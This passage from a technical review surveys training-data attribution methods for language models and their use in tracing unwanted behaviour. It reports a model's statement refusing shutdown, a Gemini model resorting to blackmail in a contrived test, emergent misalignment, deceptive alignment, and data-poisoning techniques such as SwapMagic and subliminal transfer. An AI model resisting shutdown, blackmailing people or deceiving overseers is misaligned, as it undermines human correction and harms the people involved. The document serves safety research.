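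The text-search score BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision. This task is easy for text search because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word like "himself", so BM25 returns sentences with that word, and nearly all of them use it reflexively. BM25 tied with the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else.

The 30% for reflexives is also less bad than it looks, because many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the pattern. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also gives evidence that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Dai and colleagues' retraining showed that such indirect evidence can matter. But the filtered model had all of this evidence and still failed these pairs, so a good ranking should have put more of the removed sentences at the top.

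A researcher tracing an ordinary response usually doesn't know which wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking by the right sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. An ordinary query also picks up what the response has in common with text in general. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by tracing a concept instead of a response.

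### Why facts are harder

The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". Sindlinger and colleagues kept the facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training data, which left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different phrasings. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both entities and, for less common entities, sentences that named only one.

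The full Common Corpus model got about 113 of its 601 facts right. The filtered model got 52 of those wrong, but it got about 30 right that the full model had missed, so overall accuracy barely fell. Deleting one fact can help the model recall another. For example, Warsaw no longer competes with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once it is removed from the data.

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences named only one of the two entities, and only 19% named both. Part of this probably reflects real influence, because sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences about Paris and France, and each one makes "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. Another part is a side effect of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length to keep large ones from dominating, which gives a single name a lot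 of weight in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

BM25 did badly on facts in the main test because the right and wrong sentences differ only in the name given as the answer, so subtracting one from the other leaves only that name to search for. It did substantially better with the right sentence alone. In earlier comparisons, Chang and colleagues found it better than their own influence method at finding text that states a fact, and Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found it better than TracIn. Text search is therefore the better tool for finding a document that states a fact, and it takes almost no computation. Influence scores are for finding out what changed the model, and the document that states the fact may have had little effect on it.

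### Deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples

An influence score predicts what happens when a training example gets more or less weight, so the most direct test is to change the weights and retrain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and doubted that they do. According to the summary of such findings in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), removing or upweighting the examples that influence functions select often has little more effect than doing the same to random ones.

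Luo and colleagues repeated the test on four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They traced abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on 300 abstentions and took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They deleted these examples or doubled their weight, then retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order. The effects were weak, varied between models and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Larger changes in weight did not produce steadily larger effects.

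Then they kept the same examples and rewrote the answers. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models abstain less. In both cases the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. The same contrast appeared when they traced refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark on which higher is better:

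| Change to the selected examples | Highest-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the score when it should have raised it. Rewriting them to comply halved the score. Rewriting them to refuse, however, lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

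The scores evidently found examples related to the behaviour, but they did not predict the effect of deleting them. A likely reason is that the other 97.5% of the data may still teach the same behaviour after a deletion, whereas a rewritten answer trains the model against it. Deleting a larger share of the data can work. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were harmful. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed it.

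### Does a better curvature matrix give better attribution?

The 2023 validation doesn't settle whether curvature is worth computing, because it compared the scores with the PBRF. Linearizing the PBRF gives a formula that contains the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so a method that approximates that matrix well has an advantage. Comparing the scores with the results of actual retraining is a fairer test.

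In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly. The training data were 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 networks on each half to average out the effects of chance, which took about 5,000 training runs per setting. They predicted the result for each half by adding up influence scores, then computed the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

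Simplifying the curvature usually lowered the score. In general, the exact Hessian did best, closely followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Next came the Gauss-Newton Hessian without the links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, Hong and colleagues also measured how much each step added to the error in the curvature and how much it contributed to the total loss of attribution accuracy. The one negative share means that the score rose slightly at that step:

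| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 passes | Share of lost accuracy, 10 passes | Share of curvature error, 1,000 passes | Share of lost accuracy, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

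A small error in the curvature matrix could reduce accuracy more than a large one. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the lost accuracy. This is a concern for large language models, whose training also stops well short of a minimum. After 1,000 passes, ignoring the links between layers, as K-FAC and EK-FAC both do, reduced accuracy the most. The differences between methods shrank as training approached convergence and grew with network depth.

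These results come from layers of 16 units, and none of the networks was a transformer. Hong and colleagues also used no damping. The large-scale methods use damping, which weakens the response in flat directions, where errors in the curvature are magnified most. A more exact curvature matrix may therefore help less in practice.

Evidence from language models supports this. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns and close to the best on facts, where TrackStar led. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, was consistently the weakest. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compared scores with the results of retraining GPT-2 on subsets of its data. EK-FAC did better than both K-FAC and TracIn, which uses no curvature.

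Other results suggest that the gain is small. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues. Average precision on the four patterns was 56.1% with the correction and 55.9% without it, and the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. They therefore used plain K-FAC, which saves a pass through the data. But the correction matters most when gradients from many tokens add up, as in the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues searched. Sindlinger and colleagues scored single sentences, so there may have been less to correct.

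In fine-tuning, even K-FAC may be unnecessary. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, 2025) often found plain gradients as good as EK-FAC. When Paulo and colleagues checked this by retraining on three sets of bad advice, EK-FAC separated harmful from less harmful examples only slightly better than gradient similarity, so they used the latter, which is much faster, for ten further models. They were training small add-on matrices instead of the full network, on a few thousand examples of the same kind. Pretraining data are far more varied, and without curvature, features common to most text can dominate a comparison of gradients.

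The amount of computation also depends on the setting. All these methods need a gradient for every training example they score. K-FAC adds roughly one more pass through a sample of the data, and EK-FAC adds two, but all later queries can reuse the result. On present evidence, K-FAC is worth the extra computation for searching pretraining data. The case for the eigenvalue correction is weaker. For a small fine-tuning set, it makes sense to try plain gradients first.

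### Compressing gradients by random projection

For a large model, the training gradients are the bigger computational burden because they are too large to store and slow to recompute. Random projection makes them small enough to store by multiplying each gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s, which reduces millions of numbers to k. After rescaling, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average, with a typical error of about 1/√k of the product of the original gradients' lengths, or 1.6% for k = 4,096.

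TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) applies one random matrix to the whole gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, reducing the gradient from 4 million numbers to 4,096 takes a matrix with 16 billion entries. A layer's gradient is built from input vectors and output gradients, so LoGra (Choe and colleagues, 2025) reduces these separately, to 64 numbers each. The result again has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two random matrices have only 320,000 entries in total.

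TRAK and TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also estimate curvature from the compressed gradients, so they only have to invert a small matrix. This saves computation but can change the answer. For the two-pixel images from earlier, the correct influence product is −2.8. Projecting them onto a single random direction before dividing by the curvature gives either +0.4 or −3.2, depending on the signs drawn, with an average of −1.4. Whitening the gradients before projecting, which means multiplying each by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix, instead gives about +0.8 or −6.4. Each of these results is further off, but their average is the correct −2.8, so using more random directions brings the estimate closer to it.

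Sindlinger and colleagues' version of K-FAC whitens before projecting, which may be one reason it beat TrackStar on grammar. But TrackStar also differs in using the actual training labels, as in the empirical Fisher, and in adding curvature estimated from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. The queries about facts all followed a few templates, such as "X was born in Y", so the added curvature may explain TrackStar's lead on facts.

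Compression can change a ranking a lot. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their projected scores with scores from the 2023 approach, which compresses the queries to rank 32 and leaves the training gradients uncompressed. For the same model and 500,000 sentences, the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75, although precision at 10 differed by at most 6 percentage points. This suggests that the order of sentences below the very top means little. The test doesn't show which version was closer to the truth, because it used only 16 queries per pattern and both versions are approximations.

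For image generators, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) avoided projection by using K-FAC on each layer's full gradients. It then trained a small model to reproduce the resulting rankings from the generator's internal activations, which reduced the computation per query by a factor of at least 10,000 while keeping most of the accuracy.

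### Differentiating through the training run

The main alternative to influence functions is unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step, as in the derivation by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. Curvature still changes the effect at each step, but the method doesn't require inverting a matrix or assuming that training reached a minimum.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates this derivative for the actual training run. SOURCE (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) approximates it by dividing training into a few stages and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Both should come closer to the effect of retraining than an influence function does. But they are hard to scale to many queries, so Sindlinger and colleagues left them out.

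In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods against retraining. They continued training GPT-2 on 512 short sequences, then replayed the run 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence. MAGIC's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.833 with the actual changes in loss. AdamW-influence, a related method that several of the same researchers developed, takes the AdamW optimizer's running averages into account and reached 0.845 in less time than MAGIC.

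These correlations are far higher than the ones Basu and colleagues found for deep image classifiers, but the test was much easier. With 32 sequences per batch, the whole run had only 16 updates, so the parameters were unlikely to move out of the range where a derivative is accurate. The replays also kept everything else the same, which removed the random variation between runs. The result shows that differentiating through training works over a short stretch of fine-tuning, but not whether it works over the hundreds of thousands of updates in a pretraining run. Checking that by retraining would be extremely expensive.

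### One bit per number

Heo and colleagues took compression further by storing one bit per number. Their method rotates a training gradient into EK-FAC's eigenvector directions and whitens it. It keeps the directions of highest curvature and combines them into a smaller set along which the training gradients are largest. It then stores only the sign of the gradient's value along each of these, plus one average size per layer. If the values are 3, −1, 2 and −2, it stores the four signs and the average size, 2. For a query with the values 1, 0, 1 and −1, the true dot product is 7 and the stored version gives 6.

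Keeping only the steepest directions loses little on average, although critics faulted the Arnoldi method for a similar choice because the inverse gives the most weight to flat directions. The curvature in this approximation is an average of squared gradients, so training gradients are typically small in the flat directions. After whitening with damping λ, their average squared value along a direction of curvature h is about h/(h + λ), the same factor by which damping shrinks a response. Dropping the flat directions can still spoil the score for a particular pair of examples, as it would for the two-pixel images.

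An uncompressed GPT-2 gradient takes up 162 megabytes. The one-bit method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than LoGra and two other compression methods did with 1,536. With 384 kilobytes, it nearly matched uncompressed K-FAC.

The storage savings grow with the size of the model. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, each example takes about 116 kilobytes instead of 62 gigabytes. Storing 10 million examples, as many as Grosse and colleagues scanned in 2023, would take about 1.2 terabytes instead of more than 600,000 terabytes. At 0.247 seconds per example, building the store would take one graphics processor about a month, but after that, new queries would not require any training gradients.

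Retraining the OLMo models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues instead measured how well the compressed rankings agreed with those from uncompressed EK-FAC. Results on GPT-2 gave some support for this approach, since the settings whose top examples best matched EK-FAC's also tended to predict retraining best, with a correlation of 0.95. But the comparison can't detect EK-FAC's own errors, which nobody has measured against retraining at 32 billion parameters.

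### Shared software

Open-source libraries have made such comparisons much easier. Sindlinger and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both used Bergson, a library that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues released in 2026. It can save projected or whole gradients for later queries and offers gradient similarity, TrackStar, EK-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, its developers found that K-FAC, with or without the eigenvalue correction, matches leave-one-out retraining better than TrackStar does in fine-tuning.

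The newer dattri-LLM focuses on speed. Its main idea is to choose, for each layer and operation, whether to represent a gradient as the full matrix or as the list of input vectors and output gradients from which the matrix is built. Both representations are exact. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the list is smaller for texts of fewer than 800 tokens. At 128 tokens it contains 640,000 numbers instead of 4 million. But comparing two lists requires comparing every token in one text with every token in the other, so the full matrix can be faster for long texts. The library estimates how many operations each representation would need and picks the one that needs fewer.

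Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and that it can run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it needed about a fifth as much memory as Kronfluence for K-FAC and EK-FAC, and about a seventh as much as Bergson. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because dattri-LLM compressed the curvature factors and the other two kept them at full size. With the same compression and batch size, it was still 3.8 times as fast on average as LogIX, the library for LoGra.

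## Use in tracing unwanted model behaviour

Researchers can use attribution scores to investigate a model that has said something alarming. In the 2023 talk, Grosse argued that this matters for safety because a model's words are only indirect evidence of how it works. In the extreme case, the model could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it tries to persuade people that it has, or lacks, particular desires or abilities. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's whole computation from its smallest parts, could reveal this, but Grosse considered it a very ambitious goal. Influence functions allow a less ambitious approach, in which researchers start from the surprising response, find the training text that contributed to it, and ask what the model learned from that text.

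The origin of the refusal matters because a model that refuses shutdown in order to reach a goal, instead of imitating a character, might also resist in situations that no story describes. Grosse mentioned that when the team asked the paperclip question about staplers instead, the assistant didn't produce that sort of plan. This adds to the 2023 paper's evidence for imitation, because a model working out what a goal-directed agent needs should have treated paperclips and staplers alike.

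Imitation can still be dangerous. What a model writes affects its later reasoning, so even a copied statement about wanting to avoid shutdown could lead it to act on that statement once it has the means.

Grosse thought fine-tuning would eventually matter more than pretraining. If language models start scheming against people, he thought, the cause will probably be "some weird, unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective". The 2023 searches covered only pretraining data, so they couldn't find such a cause. Fine-tuning datasets are also easier to study because they are small enough for researchers to change them, retrain the model and see what happens.

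### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of this kind, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow type of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues tried to reduce it in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists that paper as a withdrawn submission to the ICLR 2026 conference. Four of its authors are among the five who wrote *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, the study that filtered bad career advice by influence.

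Paulo and colleagues built their query from many answers instead of one. They asked the misaligned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model score every answer for alignment from 0 to 9. They subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers and weighted each answer's gradient by the result. If a question had only two answers, scoring 1 and 9, their weights would be −4 and +4. Whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancels out.

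To test the whole ranking and not only its two ends, they divided the training examples into ten groups by influence and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. This is good evidence that the scores measure a real property of each example.

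Part of the difference arises because models learn to give bad advice less well from low-influence examples. Training on only the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad answers within the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%. Models trained only on such examples still became misaligned, so low influence doesn't make an example safe.

The most influential examples also varied between models. Scores from one model helped filter data for another, but a model's own scores worked best. A developer therefore can't expect one list of dangerous examples to work equally well for every later model.

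WildGuard, a classifier that labels harmful requests and responses, is simpler than EK-FAC and better at telling good advice from bad. In a half-and-half mixture, it ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Filtering by EK-FAC still changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. When all the data were bad advice, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, whereas removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked most influential did. But a developer who knew that a whole dataset was bad advice would leave it out, so the result helps to explain emergent misalignment more than to prevent it.

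### Tracing a concept instead of a response

An ordinary query uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum with one term per token. Most tokens are ordinary even in a harmful response, so the highest-scoring training examples may match its vocabulary or subject but have nothing to do with the harm, a weakness that matters most for behaviours like these.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on misaligned opinions. When asked how to get revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. They grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and added up the influence of the examples in each group. With the ordinary query, the groups with the highest totals concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

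Their alternative, Concept Influence, traces a direction inside the model. At a given layer, the network represents a text as a vector of activations a. Researchers can look for a direction v along which, for example, "evil" answers differ from normal ones. The strength of the concept in a text x is then

c(θ) = v · a(x; θ),

and the method puts the gradient of c in the influence formula in place of the gradient of the response's log-probability. The curvature and the training gradients stay the same. For the revenge query, the top groups now concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and their influence came mostly from the misaligned part of the data.

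Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four fine-tuning datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics, each half benign and half misaligned. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained, and had a language model score the results for evil or sycophancy. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits.

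Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made a model more evil than training on the full set. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100. This is expected because half of the full set was benign, and a good ranking excludes most of the benign examples.

Concept Influence takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, but the same idea leads to two much faster methods that need no gradients or curvature. The first, projection difference, compares a training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway. If the training answer measures 5 along the evil direction and the model's own answer measures 4, the score is 1, because the model has little left to learn from it. The second, the vector filter, ignores the model's own answer and gives a score of 5.

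Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The two faster methods did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. But when the harmful examples were mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Gradients helped in this case because they measure how an example would change the model, not just what the example looks like.

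On real data, the fastest method, the vector filter, worked best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same conversational ability with an evil score of 0.8. The evil score can go up to 100, so there was little harm to remove, but this test gives no reason to use a slower influence function instead.

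### From persona features back to web text

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a representation of a harmful character that the model already learned in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines this in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples amplified a few "persona" features, and turning single features up or down changed how misaligned the models were. Data attribution linked these features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

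This resembles the 2023 finding that science fiction influenced the shutdown refusal, but villain stories alone do not appear to cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not make the models misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore matter as well as the subject.

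The documents may still have helped to form the features during pretraining. Testing this would require pretraining again without the documents, because a short fine-tuning run can't show it. The attribution plausibly explains where the features came from, but it hasn't yet been shown that removing the documents would prevent the unwanted behaviour.

### Training against toxic text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to change how a model learns, aiming to stop it from picking up toxic language during pretraining. In their first attempt, they trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the training examples by their average influence on toxic completions, removed the top ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made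 the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

They then made three changes:

- They subtracted the average gradient for harmless completions from the average for toxic ones, so that common words and punctuation would no longer score highly.
- They scored single tokens, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. They started with the documents that had the most high-scoring tokens and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens.
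- They kept the selected tokens in the training data but reversed the sign of their loss, which trains the model to make them less likely.

These are the results for a model with 1 billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions for each prompt and had a classifier rate their toxicity from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

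| Method | Average score of the most toxic completion | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Perplexity | Accuracy on a last-word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Remove text with banned words | 0.458 | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Remove text a classifier calls toxic | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Fine-tune on human preferences (DPO) | 0.437 | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
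| Steer each output with a reward model (RAD) | 0.162 | 13.8% | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, but it made the model less fluent, raising perplexity by almost a fifth. When Coalson and colleagues applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and the toxicity score still fell by a factor of 3 to 4.9.

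It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from influence functions, because IF-Guide differs from the two filtering methods both in how it chooses text and in what it does with that text. The filtering methods delete it, while IF-Guide trains the model against it. Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this second difference matters a great deal, since rewriting influential examples worked far better than deleting them. A fairer comparison would apply IF-Guide's penalty to text chosen by a toxicity classifier.

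The classifier that rated the completions had also helped to choose the toxic queries, which may have exaggerated the method's effect. With a different classifier, trained to detect stereotypes and other implicit toxicity, the score fell by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5, still a larger reduction than any other method achieved.

IF-Guide can use a small model to find toxic tokens. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one graphics processor, but a 160-million-parameter model took 7.5 hours with faster settings, and the tokens it selected worked about as well for training larger models. A small model may be enough here because a lot of toxic language can be recognized by its wording. It may still fail on more abstract behaviour, since small models in the 2023 study found only shared wording.

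IF-Guide also gave some protection against deliberate attacks. When Coalson and colleagues added text designed to provoke toxic output from a 410-million-parameter model, the attacks succeeded 22% of the time with IF-Guide and about 40% without it. Of all this work, IF-Guide is the best evidence that influence scores can help prevent a harmful behaviour, although so far only in small research models.

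### Traits passed on by distillation

Filtering assumes that some examples contribute more to the unwanted behaviour than others. This assumption may not hold in distillation, where developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an extreme case called subliminal learning. A teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way, through data that look harmless, but only if teacher and student share a base model.

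Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect in terms of a single vector added to the model's activations. The instruction to like owls affects the teacher much as adding this vector would, and the student learns the vector from the teacher's outputs. If so, training on each output pushes the student slightly in the same direction, and nobody reading the data would notice.

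Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found something similar in a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses, but no later stages. The model sometimes expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, or resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, using another teacher's responses removed both behaviours, but dropping the same prompts did not.

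In *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for ways to trace such traits. They note that having a language model read and rate each document can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but tracing becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the whole dataset. They used a test case called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model is told to like something, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and then answers ordinary requests. A student model trained on the answers comes to like Reagan even after researchers filter out every open reference to him.

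The main attribution method was MAGIC. Like an influence function, it estimates how changing the weight of a training example would affect the model's behaviour, but it works back through every training update instead of inverting the curvature of the finished model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the result as a single gradient with one entry per training example. As with influence scores, the sum of the entries for a group of examples predicts the effect of changing their weights together.

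Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the main figures. Each poisoned answer had a clean twin from a teacher without the preference. Rosser and colleagues replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with their twins, retrained the student, and measured how often it mentioned the teacher's favourite:

| How they chose the 1% | Mention rate |
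|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new variant | 31% |

If every answer had contributed equally, replacing any 1% of them should have made almost no difference, as replacing a random 1% did. The signal was therefore less evenly spread than it looked, and differentiating through training was better than reading the answers at finding the ones that mattered. The same tool can also be used for harm. When Rosser and colleagues started from clean data and used SwapMagic to choose which half to replace with poisoned answers, the mention rate reached 66%, compared with 0% for a random half.

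Rosser and colleagues also tried to find the trait without knowing what it was. Their method, GradDiff, returned the themes of British spelling, devotional language, American politics and Soviet history, and the corresponding hidden subjects were the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin. This is closer to what a safety team would need, because working out which trait to look for is a large part of the task.

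But they describe phantom transfer as an unrealistically easy test, in which the effect of changing the training data is unusually simple to estimate. The methods also took a lot of time and computation, and preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed.

Long training runs are one likely obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters while they learn a new ability. Over short stretches of training, MAGIC's predictions had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.99 with the results of retraining, while plain gradient comparisons never exceeded 0.21. Over a full run, MAGIC failed. The gradient it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update, which makes it roughly 50 to 150 times larger after 1,000 updates, and about a quarter of the scores were not finite. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlations with the retraining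 results were only about 0.2 and could easily have been due to chance.

### Use by developers

All the successful interventions so far were on models that researchers trained for experiments, so none shows that influence scores have kept a harmful behaviour out of a model the public uses.

There is also no clear public evidence that developers use influence functions to assess their models before release. Developers would most naturally report such use in a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it tried interpretability methods including activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in the alignment assessment. Attribution graphs trace an output to features inside the model, not to training examples. The summary doesn't name influence functions, which Anthropic had pioneered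 for language models, but it lists only examples, so Anthropic may have used them too.

Anthropic reviews training data as part of these assessments, and its cards for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 both have a section on this. Such a review doesn't require influence functions, since people or language models can search the data for examples that might encourage bad behaviour. Google DeepMind has also traced unwanted behaviour in its own model, Gemini, but its finding about blackmail came from changing the teacher and training again.

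## What the history shows about research without a safety aim

Safety researchers invented little of the mathematics behind influence functions. Hampel wanted estimators that a few bad observations could not ruin, and the developers of K-FAC wanted to train networks faster. People can therefore cite this history as evidence that safety funders should not ask every project to explain in advance how it will make AI safer.

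### The argument from unforeseen payoff

Neither the statisticians who developed influence functions in the 1970s nor the developers of K-FAC could have given a safety rationale for their work, yet safety researchers later needed both methods. On a simple reading of this history, a rule requiring such a rationale would have excluded useful research.

The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on luck. A good approximation of a layer's curvature is a general tool that can speed up training, help decide which weights to prune, and estimate influence. Anyone who values it for one foreseen use will undervalue it, because nobody has thought of some of its uses yet. It may also help with problems that don't exist yet. In 2015 nobody could have proposed using K-FAC to find out why a 52-billion-parameter model would refuse to be shut down, because no such model existed. If the worst problems of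 the next decade are just as hard to imagine now, a rule that allows only research with a stated use will favour problems people already understand.

This history counts against requiring a safety rationale only if the earlier work had no safety aim, the researchers could not have supplied one, and later safety research depended on the work. Such cases must also be common enough to make up for all the research that never helps anyone working on safety.

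### Motives and money

| Work | Purpose | Support or employer | Link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampel (1974) | Estimators that resist bad data | Doctoral study at Berkeley, then a university post in Zurich | None |
| Martens and Grosse (2015) | Faster training | Google, the Canadian research council NSERC, University of Toronto | None stated |
| Koh and Liang (2017) | Explaining predictions and finding faults in data | Future of Life Research Award, Microsoft Research fellowship | Money from a safety funder |
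| George and colleagues (2018) | Faster training | Researchers in Montreal and at Facebook | None stated |
| Grosse and colleagues (2023) | Understanding how language models generalize | Anthropic | Explicit aim |

Koh and Liang's 2017 paper is a poor example of research without a safety aim. Its acknowledgements thank the Future of Life Institute, which gives grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, for an award. The paper doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, and it gives ordinary reasons for explaining a prediction, such as improving the model or telling people why the model made a decision about them. But the Institute presumably expected the wider project to help reduce risks from advanced AI.

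A safety rationale would also have been easy to write, because the paper includes a security result. Koh and Liang used influence functions to make invisibly small changes to training photographs of dogs and fish so that the retrained model would misclassify a chosen test photograph. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to cause the error for 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and changing ten was enough for all but one. They retrained only the network's top layer, which made the attack easier than one on a whole network, but they presented it as a serious risk wherever attackers can influence training data.

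Hampel's work has no link to AI safety, but it is a weak example because AI safety had no funders in the 1970s, so nobody could have applied the rule. His work shows that a field can benefit from ideas older than the field itself, but this is true of almost every field and is little help in deciding how to spend a safety budget today.

The premise does hold for the remaining work, K-FAC and its 2018 correction. K-FAC appeared in 2015, two years before influence functions were applied to neural networks. Martens and Grosse could have said that a better description of curvature helps people understand how networks learn, but they could not have given a funder a specific route from there to lower risk.

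### How separate the two lines of research were

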